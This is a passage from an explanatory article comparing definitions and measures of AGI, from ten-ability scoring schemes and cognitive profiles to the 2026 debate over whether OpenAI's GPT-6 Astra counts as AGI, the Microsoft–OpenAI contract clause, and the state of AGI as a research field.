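"A Definition of AGI" scores AI systems on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. The paper gives scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
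| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The scores cover only those two models. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and reading, but neither model could store new memories. In a typical storage task, the system must summarise the end of a story that the user showed it the day before. Both models also lost marks for making things up when retrieving knowledge they already had.

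The total score depends on how one divides up mental abilities. The standard list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, which doubled its weight. If they had kept it as one and weighted the nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61%. They acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable.

"Well-educated adult" is also a higher standard than it sounds. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a college degree. The list includes calculus, world history, mental rotation of shapes and telling which of two notes is higher. Many graduates would lose marks somewhere, but nobody knows how many because the published scores do not include results from a sample of people who took the same tests.

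Economic value plays no part in the score. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a system scores 90% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 0) ÷ 10 = 81%. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 0% because one score is zero.

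Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, criticises Hendrycks and colleagues for using the arithmetic mean. The mean lets a strong ability make up for a missing one, whereas in people and complex machines, one weak part can hold back everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues had already warned that a system with no long-term memory could score 90% despite having a kind of amnesia, and they recommended publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

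Fourati's remedy is a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean. Fourati averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1. By this measure, GPT-4 scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 24%.

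These numbers are less reliable than they look. GPT-5's zero for memory storage would have made its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks, which gave 16%. A floor of one thousandth would have given about 31%, and one billionth about 8%. No memory test can distinguish between these floors. The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to small changes in scores near zero. In the example of nine scores at 90%, raising the tenth from 0% to 1% lifts the geometric mean from 0% to 57%, although the system can still remember almost nothing.

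As support, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than the arithmetic mean to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. But a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are in different units, so the resemblance could easily be a coincidence.

The choice of average depends on whether each ability is essential. A deaf scholar might score zero for auditory processing, and the geometric mean would then give that person a score of zero for general intelligence, which is absurd. The arithmetic mean would subtract at most ten points, which seems about right for hearing but far too lenient for someone who can't form new memories. Fourati's criticism is therefore right about memory, but no single formula that treats all ten abilities alike will score both people sensibly.

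### A profile instead of a score

Google DeepMind's later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties and gives no total score. Eight faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

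Testers first assess the system on every faculty, using tasks it has not seen before. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed. The result is a profile, such as the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 10th for learning.

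The new framework uses a different comparison group from Levels of AGI, although Morris and Legg worked on both. Levels of AGI would compare a system's programming with that of programmers. The new framework's sample consists mostly of people who can't program, so a system with modest programming ability would earn a high percentile.

Burnell and colleagues hold that a system which lags behind humans in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence, but they do not set a pass mark for AGI. If lagging behind means scoring below the median on any of the ten faculties, most people would probably fail too. Half the sample is below the median on each faculty, so if the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it on all ten. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the true figure would be higher, but probably still a minority.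 A system above the median on all ten would therefore be more evenly capable than most people in the sample.

So far this is a plan for measurement, and the profiles published by Burnell and colleagues describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues also report that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Three systems, six definitions

Three imaginary systems show where the definitions disagree:

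- The prover finds proofs as well as the best mathematicians and does other self-contained mental tasks as well as a skilled professional. It retains nothing that it learned yesterday.
- The desk system does all desk work better than the people who do it now, without supervision, but no physical work.
- The median system equals the median adult at everything, including physical tasks, but does not equal any specialist in that person's speciality.

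| Definition | Prover | Desk system | Median system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom: most professions | Probably not | Depends how one counts professions | Not if "typical human" means a typical practitioner |
| Grace and colleagues: every task | No | No | No |
| OpenAI: most economically valuable work | Probably not | Depends whether desk work is most of the total | No |
| Morris and colleagues: Competent AGI | Unclear | Yes | Probably not |
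| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% on ten abilities | No | Yes, if it also passes the tests of sight and hearing | No |
| Burnell and colleagues: no faculty behind humans | No | Unclear | Borderline |

The desk system causes the sharpest disagreement. Morris and colleagues would accept it, but Grace and colleagues would reject it solely because it cannot do physical work. The result under Burnell and colleagues' framework is uncertain because they list control of a body or robotic limbs as one part of generation, but do not say how much a system's score should drop without it.

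The prover could score at most 90% under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and it would fall behind people in learning or memory on Burnell and colleagues' tests. Morris and colleagues require a system to learn new skills, but they do not say how long it must retain them. In 2023 they classed ChatGPT as an Emerging AGI, so they did not think poor retention excluded a system from the general category.

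An engineer might try to help the prover by letting it keep notes and reread them each morning. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that feeding a model a long record of past events takes a lot of computation and fails on work that lasts weeks. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit that a system that looks up a historical date online has shown only that it can search. The notes should count, if they work, when the question is what the machine can do, but not when the question is whether it has a memory like a person's.

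The median system, which can do whatever an ordinary person can, falls well short of almost all these definitions. Many of them describe something well beyond any individual. A Competent AGI, for example, would have to match skilled adults across most fields of mental work, and no one person is as good at law, programming and accounting as the average professional in each. The median system would count as an Emerging AGI. It comes close to meeting only the definition from Burnell and colleagues, who compare systems with a general sample of adults. It might fall slightly short even there, since their sample leaves out people who did not complete secondary school.

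### Degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think that part of the trouble lies in sorting systems into "narrow" and "general" at all. Levels of AGI has five grades of performance above "no AI" but only those two columns for breadth. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and a Waymo self-driving car would both go in the narrow column. Yet AlphaGo only plays Go, while the car has to plan routes, avoid obstacles and obey traffic laws. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use six grades instead:

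- G.0: no ability to perform a task in any domain.
- G.1: one specific task. AlphaGo belongs here.
- G.2: a set of closely related tasks, such as those involved in driving. This is Waymo's grade.
- G.3: several domains that call for different mental abilities. ChatGPT-3.5 is at this grade.
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: all human cognitive tasks.

Their reason is practical. They study AI agents, systems that pursue goals with limited outside control, and they want regulators to be able to forecast an agent's effects. A specialised agent can do serious harm in its own field but is unlikely to cause trouble in many sectors at once, so rules for that field may be enough. A more general agent can carry risks from one sector to another, and people may use it in ways its makers did not expect. A regulator who knew only that an agent was "not general" could not tell how far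 its effects might spread.

The scale still does not specify how to count domains, and the distance from G.3 to G.4 is very large. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also give Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that could operate a computer, the same G.3 grade as ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat. They record most of the difference between the two on separate scales for autonomy, effect on the world and goal complexity. The upper grades require an agent to operate "successfully" in each domain, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not specify whether that means as well as an average adult or as well as a specialist. The median system could therefore be a G.5 or something much lower, depending on which people it has to match.

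## Whether AGI has been reached: the claims of 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can also operate a computer by itself. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). He left readers to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI but added, "I think we're there" (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train Astra.

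Brockman was vaguer in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI a "blurry thing" and thought the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be Astra, the one before it or the one after. About a week before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not quite at AGI but by the end of 2026 would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI. At about the same time, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put OpenAI 80% of the way there. The Chinese technology site Huxiu reported both remarks in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

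Huang had announced AGI before. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that in March he defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but did not mention that test in his September post. In late August he had told investors that the milestone was senseless, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Nvidia's profit from excitement about AI is a good reason to ask Huang for evidence, though it does not show that his claim is false.

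### The argument behind the claim

Written out in full, the claim is a short argument:

1. AGI is any system that meets definition D.
2. Astra meets D.
3. So AGI is here.

Neither man specified D, a test, or how much evidence would be enough, as the AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, complained in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The argument is valid whatever D is, but it is hard to find a D that makes both premises convincing. If D is "can attempt any task that a user can put into words", Astra clearly meets it, but so did much weaker chatbots, and most critics would say that this isn't what AGI means. If D is the standard from the expert surveys, doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, almost everyone would accept that a machine that met it was AGI, but Astra does not meet it.

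Many of the people arguing about Astra disagreed about how to define AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He was assuming that an AGI must match all human cognitive abilities. Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to the first large language models, could agree with Walsh about all of Astra's failures and still call it an AGI.

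OpenAI has published definitions of AGI that Brockman could have used. Its charter sets the standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and another definition is "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that the second definition leaves open which humans and which tasks it covers, as such definitions usually do, and also what tools or memory the system may use.

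### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The most impressive evidence about Astra itself comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games that tests how efficiently a system learns. In the spring of 2026, the leading models could hardly play them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, later gave Astra two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

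The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. Astra plays a game through many separate requests. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other harness used features OpenAI had designed for its own models. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

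The higher score is legitimate, since the second harness told Astra nothing about the games and any developer can use the same features. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with humans, who keep their train of thought between moves. But the standard harness is better for comparing models with each other. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, although Sol had used the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this, including in the site's own coverage, and gives the like-for-like figures as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large jump in one generation.

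Harnesses can also greatly improve other models' results. One built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from a score of 30.2% to clearing every level. If clearing the games with a helpful harness were enough for AGI, Opus 5 would qualify too.

In OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. Its own notes evidently left out much of what it needed to remember.

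ARC Prize also compared Astra with about 500 members of the public. For each level, the human baseline was the median number of actions taken by the players who finished it. In OpenAI's harness, Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. It did this partly by inventing a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a planned move. ARC Prize admits that it was wrong to expect people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could solve the games.

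In Chollet's terms, Astra needed less experience than a typical person to master these games. But his formula also divides by prior knowledge, which a count of actions doesn't measure. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it is "not claiming" that Astra has this ability. Much of what people learn has no fixed rules or closed-ended goals, unlike these games.

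### Scores on workplace tasks

On tests closer to paid work, Astra improved on its predecessor but was far from perfect. These are some of the percentages that the company published at launch in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

| Test | Subject | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Advanced mathematics | 97.6 | 83.0 | 87.8 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 |
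| Agents' Last Exam | Operating a computer | 59.3 | 53.6 | 55.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9 | 37.3 | 55.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Hard academic questions | 57.2 | Not given | 65.0 |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4 | 18.1 | 31.4 |

Small differences in the table mean little. OpenAI changed five figures in its announcement after publication, and The Next Web reports that one Claude score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. On the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scored 61, about the same as Sol and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. So anyone who calls Astra an AGI because of its all-round ability should probably say the same of Fable 5.1.

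Astra's score of 41.4% on AutomationBench does not show whether it meets the charter's definition, because the definition requires a comparison with people and OpenAI's table has no human scores. Evidence about reliability is more useful, because the charter also requires a high degree of autonomy. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept for unsupervised work, but for only about 70 minutes at 80%.

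Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not reached AGI. GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, had moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, but only after he supervised it for three hours. Halperin also argues that if investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for every extra point of growth. The 5% or 10% growth that some AI executives talk about would therefore push real rates to somewhere near 10%, but Astra's release hardly moved them. He cites research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have fallen slightly, on average, around major model releases.

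This is decent evidence that investors do not expect an economic explosion. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a machine could match a well-educated adult and still be too expensive or too tightly regulated to change growth much.

### Older tests and a bet

The AGI Society tried to supply the missing D by comparing Astra with tests researchers had proposed over the decades. It lists Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain by how they built it. It also lists the coffee test, in which a robot makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which asks whether machines can do the jobs people are paid for. The society concludes that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

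For some of these tests, the only evidence comes from earlier GPT models, and nobody has tried Astra on several others. The society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The discovery is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it does not count towards Astra's generality.

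Another test on the society's list comes from a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI sceptic, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. At the end of 2024 they agreed on ten tasks and odds of 10:1, with Brundage betting that AI would manage at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a new film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. In comments quoted on a discussion forum under the title *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote when Astra came out that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten.

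That was a strict reading. Astra had at least partial success at learning new games on ARC-AGI-3, although those games are much simpler than commercial ones.

Marcus answered Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions". Critics also object to Marcus's own use of definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* observes that Marcus helped to write the definition based on a well-educated adult, then switched the debate to his ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. This criticism is fair if the tasks are requirements, since hardly any well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. But Marcus and Brundage proposed success at eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality, not as a requirement for it. A system that failed might still be general, since most people are general and would fail too.

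### The case that AGI came before Astra

Some researchers thought the September announcements were late. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, had already declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, based on the language models of the time. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system gains a much broader capacity by mastering it.

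Human cognition does not fit this theory easily. Musser notes that some people with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models are built differently and do not cleanly separate linguistic and reasoning abilities. This reply is reasonable because his claim is about how machines can become general, not how people do. However, his standard is low, since a system can meet it by attempting everything, even if it does most of it badly.

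*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) presented a more demanding version of the case in Nature in February 2026, seven months before Astra. The four academics, two of them philosophers, answered yes. They wrote that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* They sort the evidence into three ascending levels: roughly what a person shows through basic schooling and ordinary conversation, expert performance in many fields, and superhuman performance such as revolutionary discoveries. They consider the first two levels met, as Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, and they do not require the third because hardly any human would meet it.

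Chen and colleagues argue mainly that, in fairness, we should judge machines the way we judge other people. We conclude that people are intelligent from what they say and do, without inspecting their brains or expecting them to be good at everything.

One objection is that the human and machine cases differ. Our concept of intelligence comes from humans, whose intelligence is a natural phenomenon that nobody fully understands, whereas engineers designed language models to predict text. Knowing how a machine was built does not by itself show what it can't do, but the objection is stronger when combined with Chollet's point about chess. Passing a difficult exam is good evidence of general ability in a person, but weaker evidence in a machine that may have seen thousands of similar questions. Unfamiliar tests such as ARC-AGI-3 reduce this problem, so Astra's results there support Chen and colleagues'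 argument more than another exam score would.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a different criticism. It argues that "human-level intelligence" refers to a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in *Nature* is yes in one sense and no in another.

### What the AGI pioneers still find missing

Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, has used Astra and is not convinced. He told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He may be underrating it in mathematics. Mathematicians have known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the figure to 240. With Astra's help, OpenAI reduced it to 186. Astra also improved part of a result about unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. A person who did this would be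 called creative, at least within number theory, though it doesn't settle whether Astra is as original in other fields, such as fiction.

Goertzel's other complaint is that current models cannot keep learning. Brockman disputes how much this matters. He told Stratechery that whether a system stores a memory in its internal settings or on a scratchpad is a detail, as long as it learns from its user and adapts. He added that scratchpads had worked far better than anyone expected two years earlier. OpenAI has since let Astra search its earlier work on long coding tasks. Brockman is probably right about looking up a fact or remembering a customer's preferences. But the two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that notes are a worse substitute when a system has to build on its own recent thinking. Neither harness tests whether a system would be better at its job after a year.

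Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects to how much today's systems consume. He thinks a truly intelligent machine would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. Humans fall far short of this standard. A more modest version, that a general intelligence should not need most of the internet to reach an adult's level, follows naturally from Chollet's definition but is irrelevant under a definition based on performance.

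Rebecca Johnson goes further than any of them. She does not believe that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to support the judgement. But if the term has no settled meaning, neither "Astra is AGI" nor "Astra is not AGI" means much until the speaker supplies a definition. Altman has come close to this view, calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", although he also predicted when his company would achieve AGI.

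### Why better systems bring more disagreement

The argument over whether AGI has been reached can grow as the evidence improves. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared progress towards AGI to driving towards a region with a vague boundary. Suppose two people are driving to the Alps and disagree by 50 kilometres about where the Alps begin. When they are 800 kilometres away, the disagreement makes no practical difference, and both can say that they have a long way to go. Once they reach the foothills, they will disagree about whether they have arrived.

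In the same way, it did not matter in 2005 whether AGI required continual learning or a robot body, because every system failed every definition. Astra meets some definitions and fails others. On this account, the arguments of 2026 are a sign that AI is now close enough to AGI for the choice of definition to matter, and they should die down once systems are capable enough to meet everybody's definition.

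Aguilera Briones gives a less hopeful explanation, using the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an "essentially contested concept". Gallie meant words from politics, art and morality whose proper use competent speakers never stop disputing. Two people can both know all the facts about a country's elections and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, partly because "democracy" is a term of praise. "Intelligence" also combines description with praise, has many parts that people can weigh differently, and is open to revision as new cases turn up. More evidence about what machines can do would not settle such a disagreement.

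Gallie also required the rival parties to recognise a shared example of the thing in question, and Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets that condition. Even the obvious candidate, human beings, is disputed, because Goldfeder and colleagues deny that people are general.

If a machine could do everything any person can do, Irving's comparison implies that nearly everyone would call it AGI, while Gallie's idea implies that some people would still refuse. Bach's objection shows how this could happen, since such a machine might still learn wastefully. Most of the other objections to Astra concern abilities that it lacks or has not shown, and that better systems could demonstrate. So Irving's comparison probably explains more of the present dispute than Gallie's idea, which would account for the smaller part that remains however much AI improves.

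Huxiu argues that the disagreement itself shows AGI has not arrived, because no one would dispute the status of a machine that had truly crossed the threshold. This follows only if everyone agrees on where the threshold is. When it is vague, people disagree both before and after a machine crosses it.

### The contract that depended on the definition

For several years, a great deal of money depended on what AGI meant. Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to use OpenAI's models in its own products. According to Huxiu, which gives the fullest account of what followed, OpenAI insisted on a clause that would end Microsoft's rights to any later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI. The clause was meant to stop a single company from owning something so important, but the contract did not clearly define AGI.

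This gave the two companies opposite incentives. OpenAI could free itself from the agreement by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft had reason to deny that AGI had been reached. When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies reportedly added a trigger that was easier to measure, under which Microsoft's exclusive rights would end when OpenAI's systems could generate profits of around $100 billion. But profit is a poor test of AGI, because products with no general intelligence, such as the iPhone, also earn billions.

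OpenAI restructured in October 2025, leaving Microsoft with about 27% of the company. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI would not be the sole judge of its own claim. The panel would still have needed a definition, and its members might well have disagreed in the same ways as the experts who commented on Astra. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft jointly stated that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed.

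Microsoft and OpenAI removed the AGI trigger two months later. According to Huxiu, the April 2026 agreement lets Microsoft use OpenAI's technology until 2032 and gives it a share of revenue until 2030, whether or not anyone declares AGI. The companies may have had many commercial reasons for the change, and Huxiu does not speculate about them. The fixed dates did spare both companies the risk of a lawsuit over what AGI means.

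When a reporter at the Astra briefing asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more about the company's mission. Before April, OpenAI's president would almost certainly have alarmed Microsoft's lawyers by saying "I think we're there," even though only a declaration by the company's board could have triggered the agreement's AGI clause. By September, he could say it without contractual consequences.

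## Whether AGI is a research field

AGI has some features of a research field. The AGI Society, which complained that Brockman and Huang had offered no definition of AGI, holds a conference every year, and AGI researchers have their own peer-reviewed journal. But members of a field usually also work on the same problem with shared methods, train newcomers, find money for the work and agree on what would count as success. Particle physicists, for example, have a rule for how strong a signal must be before anyone announces a new particle. AGI researchers have no such rule and few methods in common.

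### The AGI community

About 40 researchers attended the 2006 workshop that Goertzel and Klein organised. According to Wang, they could not agree on what AGI was or how to achieve it, but they did agree that researchers should study intelligence as a whole instead of one ability at a time. Few people in mainstream AI accepted this at the time, so the group started its own conference in 2008 and the open-access *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* in 2009. It also founded a nonprofit society to coordinate the community.

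The community is still small. The AGI Society's *The 19th Annual AGI Conference* puts attendance at over 500 a year, including people who watch online, and lists four paper prizes for 2025 totaling $3,500. By comparison, the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, in February 2025, had 700 attendees and many more online.

The society scheduled its latest conference, AGI-26, for 27 to 30 July 2026 at San Francisco State University. Invezz's *AGI-26 brings top researchers together to debate future of AI* (2026) lists speakers from Google DeepMind, MIT and Tufts University, along with Karl Friston, known for his neuroscience-based theories of perception. The AGI Society's call for papers, *AGI-26*, describes the series as the only major one devoted "wholly and specifically" to human-level general intelligence and beyond. The qualifier matters because the big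 machine-learning conferences also publish a great deal of research on general-purpose models, among other topics.

The subject is still unsettled. At the 18th AGI conference, held in Reykjavik in 2025, researchers were still writing papers about what intelligence is and whether it can be measured. One volume from the conference, as listed in dblp's *18th AGI 2025*, opens with "On the Definition of Intelligence". The same volume includes a paper that applies Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting systems, to measures of machine intelligence.

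Training is less developed than publishing. Wang collects teaching materials for students, and the conference gives a $250 prize for the best student paper. But newcomers seem to qualify in an established subject first, usually computer science. For example, one of the doctoral students who gave a keynote in 2025 was in the computer science department at Reykjavik University.

### Research programmes with little in common

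Wang describes 13 representative AGI projects and sorts them by the aspect of human intelligence they try to reproduce:

| What the project reproduces | Reasoning behind it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The brain produces intelligence, so a machine should copy the brain | Hierarchical Temporal Memory |
| Behaviour | An intelligent machine acts the way people do | ACT-R, ChatGPT |
| Capability | An intelligent machine solves practical problems that only people can solve now | Cyc |
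| Function | Intelligence is a set of abilities such as learning, reasoning and planning | Soar, OpenCog |
| Principle | Intelligence follows a few general rules for doing the right thing | AIXI, NARS |

ACT-R and Soar are cognitive architectures, designs for a whole mind in which basic parts such as memory and learning stay the same for every task. ACT-R, led by John Anderson at Carnegie Mellon University, stores skills as if-then rules. When several rules fit the situation, it estimates the benefits and drawbacks of each and follows the best one. Researchers compare its results with those of people doing the same task.

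AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score for universal intelligence, but no computer, however powerful, can run it. Hutter therefore devised AIXItl, a version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers.

OpenCog is Goertzel's open-source platform for building and sharing AI programs. His design for a mind on it has parts for every aspect of intelligence, and he predicts that the complete version, running on a large enough network of computers, would reach and surpass human-level intelligence. His team first used the design to control characters in virtual worlds and a small humanoid robot.

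NARS is Wang's attempt to build a system that fits his definition of intelligence. It uses a single logic for reasoning, learning and planning. Wang is building it in four stages, each with a more expressive logic than the last.

An advance in one of these programmes may be useless to the others. A better way to choose between ACT-R's rules would not help Hutter prove anything about AIXI, and Wang warns that the best way to pursue one of the five aims is usually a poor way to pursue the rest. The researchers share a problem only in the very loose sense that they are all trying to reproduce "intelligence" in a computer.

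People working on AGI also have no common standard of success. The AGI Society itself says that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Better definitions would only partly solve this. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and have the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive and how risky it is.

AGI research has enough institutions to count as a small field, though its members cannot easily build on each other's results. Wang argues that the subfields of AI as a whole also lack a common foundation, and AI is still generally accepted as a field.

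### Counting the projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, twice tried to list every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries.

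Most of the increase came from a wider search. For the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the business database Crunchbase, and followed up suggestions from readers. When they applied the new methods to 2017, they found 70 projects active that year. Thirteen of those had since stopped and 15 new ones had started, so the real increase was two.

To qualify, a project had to call itself AGI or be trying to build something that people consider AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. It also needed some public sign of activity between 2018 and 2020, but a blog post was enough, because the research itself might be private. Fitzgerald and colleagues separately listed projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of doing so.

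The number of projects is a poor measure of where the effort was going. The largest projects had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest, and Goertzel led two of the 72. The four largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-research projects based in Lausanne (Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project).

Funding was available, but funders wanted different things. About half of the projects were in private companies, many of which hoped to sell AGI as a product. Military research agencies paid for basic research at several universities. The European Commission supported the Human Brain Project, hoping that a computer simulation of the brain could revive Europe's economy. A researcher could get funding for any of these purposes without persuading anyone that AGI was a research field.

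Fitzgerald and colleagues left out teams that worked only on deep learning, unless the teams explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. So many people were using deep learning in 2020 that including them all would have shown only that it was popular. The exclusion matters more now because deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, is the method behind today's language models.

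### How companies took over the word

The systems that people now call general came out of deep learning, which began to make rapid progress around 2012. Several large companies went on to describe their results as steps towards AGI. By 2023, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all said they aimed to build AGI, according to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023).

These companies adopted few of the AGI community's methods. ChatGPT does not use Wang's logic or Goertzel's design for a mind. Some members of the community had expected deep learning to fall short, and Wang and others argued in 2016 that AGI would need other kinds of algorithm. Nobody has shown that NARS, OpenCog or Soar can attempt nearly as wide a range of tasks as a language model, so the companies' approach looks better on present evidence.

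The older programmes may yet prove partly right. Musser notes that language models can now call on other programs to make up for their weaknesses, and the harness that raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score did so by preserving the model's reasoning. This resembles what Wang calls the hybrid approach, in which engineers develop separate abilities first and then connect them. Engineers at the companies may have reached it simply by fixing faults in their products.

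There was more continuity in people than in methods. Legg, for example, had worked for Goertzel before he co-founded DeepMind, and the AGI conference now invites speakers from companies such as Google DeepMind and Meta. But an engineer at OpenAI can spend years trying to build AGI without reading the AGI journal, because the engineer's methods, training and colleagues all come from machine learning. For that engineer, AGI is a goal within this different and much larger field. Wang complains that many people now think "AGI" and "large language model" mean the same thing and have never heard of the alternatives.

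### Why researchers avoided the word and then adopted it

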